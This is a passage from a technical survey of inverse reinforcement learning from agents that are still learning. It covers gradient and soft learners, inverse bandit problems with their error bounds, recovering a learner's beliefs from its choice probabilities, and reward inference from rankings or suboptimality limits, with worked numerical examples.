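Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on their grid of five areas, this time without giving the observer the learner's parameters. The learners used Q-learning, a policy gradient method, soft policy iteration or soft value iteration. Over 20 runs, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four learners. The method of Jacq and colleagues did not recover the policy gradient learner's weights, and it needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. This experiment comes closer to testing identification because it compares the weights themselves, although only after rescaling.

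They then trained PPO learners on Reacher and Hopper and gave both methods the data from updates 10 to 20, leaving out the noisier early ones. LOGEL found a useful reward in both environments, though the observer learned more slowly than the learner on Reacher. The soft method again failed on Hopper.

The two methods started with different information. The soft method had to learn its reward with a neural network, whereas the researchers chose the reward features for LOGEL. For Hopper they chose only two, the distance the robot had just moved and the squared size of its action. LOGEL therefore only had to find the balance between moving and saving effort, and it could not have inferred a reward for falling itself. Its success on Hopper may be due more to these features than to the assumption that the learner follows the gradient.

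Ramponi and colleagues also tried T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked behaviour. They ranked later policies above earlier ones. T-REX did worse than LOGEL on Hopper and failed on Reacher. They call the comparison unfair because T-REX was not designed for this problem.

A preliminary test applied LOGEL to a simulated driver learning to enter a busy road. The driver's policy was a set of adjustable rules with no gradient, so LOGEL had to approximate it with a simpler policy. The table compares the true and inferred weights after ten updates.

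| | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Inferred weight | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

The researchers describe the true and inferred reward weights as quite similar, and both rewards put nearly all their weight on crashes. But the inferred reward gives time about 25 times too much weight relative to crashes, so a driver who optimised it would accept about 25 times as much crash risk to save a given amount of time.

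### One continuing stream

In these experiments, the observer knows from the batches when the policy changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Kavinayan Sivakumar and colleagues consider a gradient learner that keeps updating as it acts, so the observer sees only one short run from each policy. They group B consecutive runs into a bundle and clone a single policy from it, as if the learner had not changed between runs. They then use the differences between clones in place of the parameter changes and train a neural network to learn the reward that best explains them.

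A larger bundle contains more data but mixes more policies. Suppose that from one run to the next, no state's action probabilities change by more than ε in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. If each run has T steps and the observer chooses among |Π| candidate policies, the average squared error of the cloned policy is at most

4γ(B−1)ε/(1−γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B−1)²

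with probability at least (1−δ)². The middle term falls as the bundle grows and the other two rise, so some bundle size gives the smallest bound.

The bound is too weak to explain the paper's experiment, which used a discount of 0.999 and bundles of 15 runs. With those values, the first term is about 56,000ε. Since the squared error cannot exceed 1, the bound rules anything out only if ε is below about 0.000018. At that rate, a learner could shift an action's probability by at most nine percentage points over the experiment's 5,000 runs, which is hardly enough to learn the task. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each one depends on the one before.

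The method nevertheless worked in practice. The learner had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 20, through squares with rewards between −5 and −2. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 ± 0.9 on average, compared with 57.5 ± 4.2 for one trained on the true reward. The observer could infer the rough shape of the reward from only the first 750 runs.

When Sivakumar and colleagues trained the reward network ten times on the same task, its estimates varied least for the squares the learner visited most and varied widely for the bottom-left corner. The average reward stayed at about 57.9 when the cloning network had 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the learner's 16, but fell to 46.9 when it had 32.

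### Several learners at once

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the soft method to several agents that learn in the same environment and try to infer each other's rewards. Each agent sees all the states and actions but only its own rewards. The paper's example is self-driving cars from different companies, one of which may prefer speed and another safety.

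Each agent evaluates its policy while the others keep theirs fixed, and then all of them make a soft update at the same time. During the evaluation, an agent can treat the others as part of the environment, so the single-agent formula applies. One update reveals the agent's reward, averaged over the others' actions, up to shaping. Because the others change their policies too, later updates reveal different averages and, unlike those of a lone soft learner, can add information about the reward. An agent's update may even lower its return if the others also change, but the inference still holds because it relies only on the update rule.

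Caliskan and colleagues also prove error bounds that are new even for a single learner. Suppose the observer uses its inferred reward to predict the learner's next policy, and every predicted log-probability is within δ of the true one. Then, for some shaping, every inferred reward is within

δα(1 + γ)

of the true reward. To see why, note that the soft Q-functions for the two rewards differ by at most αδ after shaping. The reward equals Q minus the discounted value of what follows, which adds an error of at most γαδ.

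A low temperature makes the bound smaller for a given δ, but it also makes inferior actions exponentially rarer, and the bound requires the prediction to be accurate for all of them. The alternative bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted policies, which gives rare actions little weight, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

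In Caliskan and colleagues' experiment, two agents moved around a 3-by-3 grid for ten rounds of learning. The correlations between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.42 to 0.60, which the researchers call high. In a cross-check, two inferred rewards had correlations of 0.55 and 0.47 with their own true rewards, and 0.40 and 0.32 with each other's true rewards.

Correlation is a poor test of identification because shaping changes it. In the two-state world, the original reward and the version shaped so that staying earns zero have a correlation of 0.13, although no observer of the learner's policies could tell them apart. A modest correlation could therefore mean a poor estimate or a good estimate with a different shaping.

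### Sample rates for converged learners

In recent work on converged soft learners, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study fixed-length tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights inferred from n complete runs of the learner falls in proportion to 1/n, once n is large enough. Earlier error bounds, which measured how well the inferred reward explains the behaviour, shrank only as 1/√n.

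They also prove that no method can do substantially better in a deterministic environment if some reward in the class fits the learner exactly. In that case, the squared error is at least a constant times αd/n with probability at least one half, even if the observer already knows the weights approximately. Both results require every combination of features to affect behaviour, much like the rank condition for gradient learners.

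Belomestny and colleagues instead use one long record of N consecutive actions. Because successive states are correlated, the record contains only about as much information as N/τ independent observations, where τ is the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. If the observer can describe the policy with a limited number of parameters, the squared error in the reward they select from the equivalence class falls as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

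Without such a description, the rate can be much slower. If the soft Q-function has smoothness β and the state consists of d numbers, the squared error falls as N to the power −2β/(2β + d). With β = 2 and d = 20, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for an observer who already knows the shaping, so ambiguity about the shaping does not cause the slow rate.

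These rates look better than the results for learners, but they measure error differently.

| Result | Learner | Data | Error it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramponi and colleagues | One gradient update | n runs | Distance between true and inferred weights |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Converged soft policy | n runs | Errors in the weights, counted by their effect on behaviour |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Converged soft policy | N consecutive actions | Errors in the reward, counted by how often the learner takes each action |
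| Caliskan and colleagues | One soft update | Predicted log-probabilities | Largest error for any action |

LOGEL's error bound shrinks as 1/√n, or 1/n for the squared error, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate is no faster. The constants are not comparable, because LOGEL's bound counts every combination of weights equally and grows when even one combination barely affects the updates.

The measure of error also explains why rare actions seem harmless in the results of Belomestny and colleagues, where the lower limit on action probabilities enters only through logarithms. An action with probability p has a squared error of about α²/(np) in its estimated reward. Their measure weights this error by p, which leaves about α²/n however rare the action is. In the two-state world at temperature 0.1, an error of 1 in the reward for leaving B would move w by 1 but add at most 0.0000003 to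 their squared error.

An observer can ignore such an error when predicting the converged learner, but perhaps not when ranking other policies, since a policy that always moves between A and B leaves B every other step. If we put the sampling error into Caliskan and colleagues' bound, which covers every action, the squared error again falls as 1/n, but with a factor of 1/p for the rarest action.

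A fair comparison would use the same learner, unknowns and measure of error before and after convergence. The two-state calculation does this, and its answer depends on whether the observer wants u or w. The upper bounds above cannot settle the question for other environments, because a larger upper bound does not prove that a method needs more data. Proving that would require lower bounds for the early updates, which Guo and colleagues provide for a learner exploring a bandit.

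## A learner exploring a bandit

The soft and gradient learners could work out how well a policy would do before they changed it, but many learners have to find out by trying things. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. It has one state and several options, each with a mean reward that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks an option and receives a random reward, which averages out to the option's mean over many tries.

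The observer sees which options the learner picks but not the rewards. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defined the inverse bandit problem as recovering each option's mean reward from these choices, and Guo and colleagues later worked out how accurately an observer can do it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change most learners' choices, so those choices reveal at most the suboptimality gaps, the differences between the best option's mean and the others.

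The final policy reveals only which option is best. An observer who also knows how often the learner tried each option during learning can rank the options, since a sensible learner tries better ones more often. To estimate how much the rewards of two options differ, the observer needs to know how the learner decides to stop trying an option.

Assuming that a learner already knows the mean payoffs can lead to a worse estimate of them than ignoring its choices. Chan and colleagues simulated learners with four options that paid either 0 or 1, and used the first five choices to infer a probability distribution over the four means. The table gives the logarithm of the density that this distribution assigned to the true means. An observer who ignored the choices would score 0.

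| How the learner chooses | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes an expert who sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option with the probability that it is the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options that could still turn out well | 0.03 | −0.30 |
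| Gittins index: the optimal rule for discounted rewards | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For three of the five learners, an observer who made the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, which was wrong here, did worse than one with no data. In the retrospective *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, Chan remarks that the bandit problem is closer to actually inverting reinforcement learning, because the observer watches a learning algorithm at work.

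### The round in which the learner gives up

Guo and colleagues begin with a learner that uses successive elimination. It goes through the remaining options in turn, trying each one once per pass. After n passes it has an average of n rewards for each option, and it allows each average an error of up to

C(n) = √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of rounds. When an option's average is at least 2C(n) below the best average, the learner drops that option for good.

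The observer does not see the averages, but the timing of the drop reveals how far apart they were. One pass earlier the difference was still smaller than the allowance, and now it is at least as large. So at the last try it must be very close to 2C(n), and the observer can estimate the gap as

2C(n) = √(8 ln T / n).

Suppose a learner has a million rounds to choose between two options that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 and otherwise pay 0. It should drop the worse option after about 8 × 13.8/0.2² ≈ 2,760 tries. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would need about 11,050 tries, but the finished policy would be the same.

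The estimate almost exactly equals the difference between the learner's two averages when it dropped the option. The remaining error comes from the averages. After 2,760 tries of each option, their difference has a standard error of about 0.013, or 6% of the gap.

A learner that uses upper confidence bounds never drops an option outright. In each round it adds the allowance C to each option's average, with n now counting that option's own tries, and picks the option with the highest total. An option it has rarely tried gets a large allowance, so the learner keeps coming back to check. Guo and colleagues look for the last time the learner tried the worse option before going back to the best one. The two totals must have been nearly equal at that point, so the difference in averages was nearly equal to the difference in allowances:

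gap ≈ C(tries of the worse option) − C(tries of the best option).

In the example, this learner would try the worse option only about 660 times in a million rounds. It loses less reward than the successive elimination learner but leaves the observer with a larger standard error, about 0.02.

### A limit for every observer

Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can do much better than this. Their result covers options that pay 0 or 1 and have means between 1/4 and 3/4. Take any such bandit, any learner, and any option other than the best, and let E[n] be the expected number of times the learner tries that option. Then there is a second bandit such that, in at least one of the two, the observer's expected error for that option is at least

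(1/16) · min(1/√E[n], 1).

The limit applies even if the observer knows the learner's algorithm and the best option's mean.

The proof takes two bandits that differ only in this option's mean, by a small amount ε. An observer who can't tell which bandit it is watching has to be wrong by at least ε/2 in one of them. To make the result as strong as possible, suppose the observer sees the rewards too. Only tries of the altered option then help to distinguish the bandits. Each try adds at most 16ε²/3 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible records. By a standard inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two bandits by at most

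ε · √(8E[n]/3).

With ε = 0.306/√E[n], this is one half, so the observer will often confuse the two. The expected error in one of them is then at least ε/4, or 0.077/√E[n]. Rounding 0.077 down gives the factor 1/16.

For the successive elimination learner above, ε is 0.006, so nobody could reliably tell from its record whether the worse option's mean is 0.5 or 0.506. The bound is 0.0012, about a tenth of the estimator's typical error, so its constant is loose. As the number of tries grows, the bound and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

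Because the proof gives the observer the rewards, the limit comes from the learner's own ignorance. A learner that has tried an option n times knows its mean only to within about 1/√n, and its choices cannot reveal more than it has found out. Guo and colleagues also prove that their two estimators come close to the limit. With K options, the expected error is at most a constant times

√(ln(E[n]·√K) / E[n]),

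provided the learner has enough rounds to identify the best option. Apart from the constant and a slowly growing logarithm, an observer who sees only the choices does as well as one who also sees every reward.

### What more exploration buys

A good learner rarely tries inferior options, so the observer's error falls slowly. Regret, the usual measure of a learner's losses, is the expected reward it gives up by not always picking the best option. With two options, regret is the gap between their mean rewards multiplied by the expected number of times the learner tries the worse one. Over T rounds, successive elimination and upper confidence bound algorithms try a worse option a number of times proportional to ln T, so the error shrinks only as 1/√(ln T).

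In the successive elimination example, increasing T from 10⁶ to 10¹² rounds doubles ln T and reduces the standard error from 0.013 to 0.009. Halving the initial error of 0.013 would require quadrupling the initial ln T, which takes 10²⁴ rounds.

Guo and colleagues therefore also consider learners that explore more than they need to. These learners replace ln T in the allowance with (Tᵖ − 1)/p, where p is between 0 and 1. This expression approaches ln T as p approaches 0, and for larger p the regret grows at most in proportion to Tᵖ. The next table compares the ordinary successive elimination learner with one that uses p = 0.25, for the same two options.

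| Rounds | Regret, ordinary | Observer's standard error | Regret, p = 0.25 | Observer's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 550 | 0.013 | 4,900 | 0.0043 |
| 10⁸ | 740 | 0.011 | 15,800 | 0.0024 |
| 10¹² | 1,100 | 0.009 | 160,000 | 0.0008 |

At a million rounds, the observer's error falls to a third and the learner's regret rises ninefold. In general, with two options, the squared error is proportional to 1/n and regret is proportional to n, so halving the error quadruples the regret. A learner has no reason of its own to accept this extra regret, though its regret per round still shrinks to zero as T grows.

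Guo and colleagues' simulations show the same relationship. They used two options with means of 1 and 0.5, normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, and between 500 and 5,000 rounds. Learners with p = 0.25 had higher regret than those with p = 0.15, but their choices allowed more accurate estimates of the rewards. With mean squared error plotted against regret on logarithmic axes, both sets of results fell on one line with a slope close to −1.

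With four options, the estimates were worst for the options with the largest gaps, because the learner stopped trying them soonest. But the error should be about the same share of the gap for every option, because an option with twice the gap gets a quarter of the tries, which doubles the error.

Two further tests used data from laboratory work, where scientists often run bandit algorithms to choose their next experiment. In one, the options were 20 protocols for charging a battery, and the reward was the battery's lifetime. In the other, the options were up to 400 fruit fly genes that might help influenza to replicate. The observer's estimates improved with longer records, and the number of genes made little difference. Laboratory work is perhaps the most natural use of the method, since someone who has only the sequence of experiments often knows which algorithm chose them. But all the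 learners were simulated, and the observer always had the right model of them.

### Exploration that reveals nothing

A learner can try bad options many times and still not be informative. Guo and colleagues describe a learner that explores at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds and then commits to the option with the highest average. Its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, so it counts as a no-regret learner. With a million rounds and two options, it would try each option about 5,000 times before committing, almost twice as often as the successive elimination learner tries the worse one.

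None of those choices depends on the rewards except the commitment. After 5,000 tries of each option, the learner would almost certainly commit to the better one whether the gap was 0.2 or 0.1, so the observer would see the same kind of record in both cases. The learner's estimate of the gap is quite accurate by then, but its choices don't depend on the gap's size. So low regret alone cannot guarantee that an observer will recover the gaps.

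Even when a learner's exploration does depend on the rewards, the observer needs to know the details of how it explores. Good learners try an option roughly ln T/gap² times, but Guo and colleagues show that an observer can't use this general result to estimate every gap as a constant times √(ln T/n), because the theory fixes the number of tries only up to a factor that can differ between options. For successive elimination the right constant is √8, which makes the formula the same as their estimator. An observer who used 2 instead would estimate the gap of 0.2 at 0.14, however many rounds there were.

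An observer who knows the form of the allowance but not its constant loses only the scale and can still tell, for example, that one option falls twice as far short as another. The same is true when the temperature or step size is unknown. Assuming the wrong rule altogether does more damage. Chan and colleagues trained an assistant that watched a learner's requests and picked options on its behalf for 50 rounds. For the learner that usually picks the option with the best average so far, an assistant with the correct model raised the total reward by 2.1, while one that assumed it used Thompson sampling lowered the total by 2.2.

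### Learners that reveal more

Win-stay, lose-shift is at the opposite extreme from exploring on a fixed schedule. The learner repeats its last choice if the reward was 1 and switches if it was 0, so the observer can reconstruct every reward, as Chan and colleagues point out. The observer can also recover the mean rewards, which the other learners' choices determine only up to a constant.

This rule is a poor way to learn because the learner never settles on one option. With success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, it would choose the worse option 37.5% of the time. Over a million rounds, its regret would be 75,000, and the observer could estimate the worse option's mean with a standard error of 0.0008. The successive elimination learner needs a trillion rounds and p = 0.25 to allow an equally precise estimate. Chan and colleagues also found that, across a range of learners, those whose first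 five choices carried more information about the best option had lower regret once an assistant helped them.

A learner can also reveal more while giving up little reward if the rewards of its options are related. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner whose options are each described by d known numbers. An option's mean reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the observer has to find the weights. The learner proceeds in increasingly long phases, and at the end of each phase it drops the options that look too far below the best.

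In an ordinary bandit, trying one option reveals nothing about another. Here every try is evidence about the same d weights, including tries of options that are almost as good as the best. The observer takes d options that the learner dropped in its last phase and that point in sufficiently different directions. It knows roughly how far below the best they must be, so it can assign each an approximate reward and solve for the weights by least squares. Guha and colleagues prove that the error falls at least as fast as

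T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)),

up to a constant, where ω is larger when the set of options is smoother around the best one. No observer can beat a rate of √(d/T), which their method approaches as ω grows. With ω = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. In the ordinary bandit, the number of rounds had to go from 10⁶ to 10²⁴.

The result requires that the options be packed densely enough around the best one and that the observer know which options the learner had not yet ruled out in each phase. The observer must also know the best option and its mean reward, although Guha and colleagues note that it could instead take the most frequently chosen option as the best and recover the rewards only up to a constant.

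### What the learner believes

The estimators of Guo and colleagues effectively work in two stages. The observer infers the difference between the learner's averages from the timing of a choice, then uses these averages as estimates of the true means. The first stage is nearly exact, and almost all the error comes from the second. An observer who only wants to know what the learner currently believes could stop after the first stage, where the lower bound does not apply.

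*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) distinguishes the true reward, which the learner ought to optimise, from the learner's changing beliefs, which describe what it appears to be optimising at each moment. The paper applies this distinction to the allocation of livers for transplant. Doctors' understanding of what makes a transplant succeed has changed over the decades, and a health authority may want to know whether a new guideline changed how much weight doctors give to some feature of the patient. To find out, it needs to know what the doctors believed, whether or not they were correct.

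A learner's beliefs can mislead an observer who wants to know the true reward. If a successive elimination learner gets unusually low rewards from an option early on, it may drop that option and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. An observer could recover the estimate perfectly and still be wrong about the option's true reward.

### Reading beliefs from choice probabilities

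Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the beliefs of learners that choose at random, a case that Guo and colleagues had left open. Their learner keeps an estimate m(a) of each option's mean and a measure of its uncertainty, σ(a). It then picks option a with probability

π(a) = v((m(a) − κ)/σ(a)),

where v is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution. The learner sets the threshold κ so that the probabilities sum to one. An option becomes more likely if its estimate is high, and an option with an estimate below the threshold also becomes more likely if the learner is unsure about it. The rule closely approximates Thompson sampling, whose probabilities have no simple formula.

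Suppose the observer knows v and the exact probabilities. Applying the inverse of v to both sides and solving for the estimate gives

m(a) = κ + σ(a) · v⁻¹(π(a)).

The observer does not know κ, but κ is the same for every option. Subtracting this equation from the one for a reference option b removes it:

m(b) − m(a) = σ(b) · v⁻¹(π(b)) − σ(a) · v⁻¹(π(a)).

Petriconi and colleagues use the option the learner picks most often as the reference, because the observer cannot be sure which option is best.

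It remains to find the uncertainties. If the learner starts with independent normal beliefs of variance σ₀², and the rewards have normal noise of variance s², then after n tries of an option

σ(a)² = 1/(1/σ₀² + n/s²).

This formula contains no reward, so an observer that knows σ₀² and s² can compute every σ by counting choices. If it knows only their ratio, it can recover the gaps up to a common factor.

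Suppose a learner with σ₀² = s² = 1 has tried one option 24 times and another 3 times, so its uncertainties about them are 0.2 and 0.5. If v is the cumulative normal distribution and the learner picks the first option with probability 0.8, then v⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and v⁻¹(0.2) = −0.84. The learner's estimate of the gap between the two options is therefore 0.84 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.59. Its uncertainty about the gap is √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54, so the true gap could well be zero or more than 1.

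### Stable inversion against informative rounds

In practice the observer has to estimate the probabilities, and v⁻¹ is very steep near 0 and 1. For the normal distribution, its slope is 2.5 at a probability of one half, 3.6 at 0.2 and 37.5 at 0.01. If the observer in the example estimates 0.809 instead of 0.8, the inferred gap rises only from 0.59 to 0.61. If the true probability is 0.99 and the observer estimates 0.999, an error of the same size raises the gap from 1.63 to 2.16.

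Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only what they call relevant rounds. In such a round the learner picks something other than the reference option, and both that option and the reference have a probability of at least some threshold. If every estimated probability is within η of the true one, the error in the inferred gap is at most

(σ(a) + σ(b)) · c · η,

where c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range the probabilities could be in. A higher threshold keeps c small but leaves fewer rounds. As the learner settles on one option, the relevant rounds become rarer still, and a learner that converges quickly provides few of them.

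This trade-off also makes it harder to infer the true gaps from the learner's beliefs. With v as the normal distribution and a threshold of 0.4, both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so v⁻¹ is between −0.25 and 0.25. The believed gap is then at most 0.36 times the learner's own standard error for it. The inversion is therefore most stable while the learner has little idea which of the two options is better. Once the learner is sure, its beliefs are a better guide to the true gaps but are harder to recover from its choices.

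The observer also needs many choices from the same policy to estimate its probabilities. Petriconi and colleagues assume that the learner updates only between batches, so all the choices in a batch come from one policy. With four options and 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.094 of the true one. Batches of 2,000 reduce this error bound to 0.043, but the record then contains only ten policies instead of 40. The guarantee requires the threshold to be more than twice the error bound, which rules out thresholds below about 0.19 for batches of 500.

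### Experiments with four options

The main experiments simulated 100 learners choosing among options with mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and a noise variance of 1. With exact probabilities, the inversion recovered the learner's beliefs up to rounding error. When the probabilities were estimated from batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, larger batches made the estimates more accurate and the identification of relevant rounds more reliable. Raising the threshold made the inversion more stable and left fewer rounds, as the theory predicts.

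Petriconi and colleagues then tested learners that do not follow their rule. Over 2,000 rounds with a threshold of 0.4, they inverted Thompson sampling and two other randomised methods, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, as if each had used the rule with a particular v. The error was smallest for Thompson sampling, which updates its beliefs exactly as the observer assumes and differs only in how it turns them into choices. The error was largest for Maillard sampling.

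The observer had the exact probabilities in this test, so the errors come only from the wrong model. The researchers kept only the runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed within 0.2 of those the assumed rule would have produced, so the results describe learners that the rule already fits fairly well. In one version with eight options, only three of the 100 Maillard sampling runs met this condition.

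One error measure used by Petriconi and colleagues adds up the errors in the relevant rounds but divides by the total number of rounds, so it falls towards zero as the learner settles, even if the inferred gaps get no better. With eight options it became very small because hardly any rounds were relevant, and they warn against reading this as an improvement. The average error over the relevant rounds alone does not have this problem, and in the four-option test it levelled off instead of falling to zero.

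For an observer who sees a single stream of choices rather than batches, they tried estimating each probability from the previous 20, 50 or 100 choices. With 100 choices, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.05 even if the policy doesn't change, and any change adds to the error. They offer no guarantee for this method, although its errors generally shrank as the learners settled.

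A wrong assumption about the learner's starting uncertainty did less lasting harm. When the observer's value of σ₀² for one option was between a quarter and four times the true value, the errors were largest early on and then mostly faded, because the count n comes to dominate the formula for σ. The errors were largest when the mistake was about the best option, which is part of the comparison in every relevant round.

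## A learner known only to improve or to have low regret

The inferences so far depend on knowing how the learner turns its reward into a new policy, which an observer of a person rarely knows. The observer may know only that the person improves with practice, or does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice would have done. These assumptions are more likely to be correct than an assumed update rule, but they usually constrain the reward with inequalities instead of equations.

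### What an improvement rules out

Suppose the two-state learner switches from tossing a coin in each state to always going in A and always staying in B. It is equally likely to start in either state. With the rewards for staying shaped to zero, its average return is 0.5u + 0.5w before the switch and 0.5u after it. An observer who knows only that the second policy earns more can conclude that w is negative, but learns nothing about u, which contributes equally to both returns.

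The observer of the greedy learner saw the same switch but also knew the update rule and that the second policy was optimal, and so could place the ratio w/u between −3 and −0.5. Neither observer can determine the scale of u and w, because doubling both changes none of the inequalities.

If the observer already knows that the last policy is optimal, learning that it beats an earlier one can only rule out ties, because the last policy earns at least as much as any other under every reward that makes it optimal. Comparisons between policies not known to be optimal can reveal more. Suppose the learner first always stays, then always leaves A and leaves B one time in ten, and finally always leaves A and never leaves B. The average returns of these policies are 0, 0.571u + 0.143w and 0.5u. If each is higher than the one before, then −4u < w < −u/2. This puts w/u between −4 and −0.5 without assuming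 an update rule or that the last policy is optimal.

A policy's return is linear in the reward, so comparing two policies gives a linear inequality on the reward. An observer who could compare all pairs of policies would know their full ranking, and therefore the reward up to shaping and positive scaling. A learner's record contains only some of these comparisons, and the inequality each one gives depends on where the learner starts. If it always started in A, the switch from coin-tossing to the best policy would imply only that w < u.

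Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built the T-REX algorithm on comparisons of this kind. It trains a neural network to predict a reward for each state, so that higher-ranked runs get higher totals. If two runs have predicted totals R₁ and R₂, the algorithm takes the probability that the second is better to be

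exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and it adjusts the network to make the observed ranking as likely as possible. In their simulated robot tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by their true returns. They also report that the method can learn good policies just by watching a novice improve unevenly over time. Policies trained on the inferred rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

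The formula does not remove the ambiguity. Applied to the average returns before and after the two-state learner's switch, it gives the observed order a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.5w)). This probability keeps rising as w becomes more negative, and it does not depend on u.

Fitting rankings this way can even favour the wrong action, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. In a version of their example, there are three options and the first is the best. One demonstrator always picks the first option, two pick the second 99% of the time and the first otherwise, and one always picks the third. The observer knows only that the last demonstrator did worse than each of the others. If the rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the most likely reward gives everything to the second option, because two of the three better demonstrators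 favour it. If a learner passed through these policies from worst to best, the observer would also know that always picking the first option beats mostly picking the second, and the formula would then give all the reward to the first option.

### Knowing how far each policy falls short

An ordering shows which policy is better but not by how much. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) suppose that the observer sees an optimal agent and several worse ones. For each worse agent, the observer knows a limit ξ on how far its return falls below the optimal return from any starting state. Their example is a racing team that employs professional drivers, test drivers and newcomers. A learner that is observed until it reaches an optimal policy fits this description, provided the observer knows roughly how good its earlier policies were.

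The optimal policy reveals that its unused actions have a shortfall c(s,a), but not how large it is. A worse agent that takes some of these actions puts a cap on them. Its total loss is the sum of their shortfalls, weighted by how often it takes them, so

Σ N(s) · π(a|s) · c(s,a) ≤ ξ,

where N(s) is its expected discounted number of visits to s. This holds from every starting state. In the two-state world, the coin-tossing policy falls short of the best one by 0.75 from A and by 1.25 from B. An observer who knows that it falls short by at most 1.25 can conclude that neither staying in A nor leaving B has a shortfall above 1.67. The true shortfalls are 0.5 and 1.5.

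The cap is tightest when the worse agent behaves differently from the optimal one but does almost as well. The cap is loose for actions the worse agent rarely takes, because the observer has to divide ξ by a small probability. Rare actions also increase the number of samples needed to estimate the set of possible rewards. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this estimation never takes fewer samples than it would with an optimal agent alone. When the worse agents are close to optimal, the number of samples can also contain a factor of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability with which they take their actions.

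Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal agent. Their observer has several policies and, for each one, a limit ε on how far its return can fall below the best possible. The observer keeps every reward under which all the policies stay within their limits. Kim and colleagues allow only non-negative rewards that sum to one, which fixes the units of the limits.

The next table applies such limits to the two-state world, without this restriction on the rewards. Averaged over the two starting states, the coin-tossing policy falls short of the best one by 1, and the policy of always staying falls short by 0.5.

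| What the observer knows | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| The final policy is optimal | u ≥ 0 and w ≤ −u/2 |
| Also, coin-tossing falls short by at most 1 | The same, with w ≥ −2 |
| Also, always staying falls short by at most 0.5 | The same, with w ≥ −2 and u ≤ 1 |
| The final policy is optimal, and both shortfalls are known exactly | u = 1 and w = −2 |

Unlike an ordering, these limits bound the scale of the reward from above. But u = w = 0 satisfies any number of them, because no policy falls short when all policies earn the same return. To exclude this solution, the observer has to know that one policy's return exceeds another's by at least some positive amount. Kim and colleagues show how to include this information and that the amounts add up along a chain of comparisons. If each of ten updates raised a learner's return by at least 0.1, then under every reward that remains possible,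 the last policy's return is at least 1 higher than the first's.

A new policy shrinks the set exactly when that policy would fall short by more than its limit under some reward still in the set. In the table, the limit on coin-tossing leaves rewards with u as high as 4. Always staying would fall short by 2 when u is 4, so a limit of 0.5 on always staying removes some of these rewards.

Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. The set shrinks if the new limit is less than the share of time the new policy spends on state–action pairs that no earlier policy visited, divided by the number of pairs that earlier policies did visit. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can never hold after the coin-tossing policy has visited every pair, yet in the example the set still shrinks when the policy that always stays is added.

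### Recovering what an optimal policy would have revealed

Kim and colleagues then compare the remaining rewards with those that fit the best policy, which the observer may never have seen. They define the mismatch as the largest amount by which the best policy could fall short of optimal under any remaining reward. If the mismatch is zero, every remaining reward fits the best policy.

Their first theorem applies when the observed policies come close to the best one. Let d\* list the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on each state–action pair. Let d be the same list for any mixture of the observed policies, and ε the average of their limits in that mixture. The mismatch is then at most

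‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The mixture falls short by at most ε, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing d with d\* changes the return by at most the first term. For a learner approaching the best policy, the late policies make this bound small, and the early ones need not contribute anything.

The second theorem does not need any policy to be close to the best one. Take a wrong reward, under which the best policy falls short by more than δ. The observer can exclude it by finding an observed policy k and a reference reward that fits the best policy, with two properties:

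- Under the reference reward, policy k falls short by nearly its whole limit εₖ, and at least by εₖ − δ.
- Changing from the reference reward to the wrong one raises the best policy's return by more than it raises policy k's.

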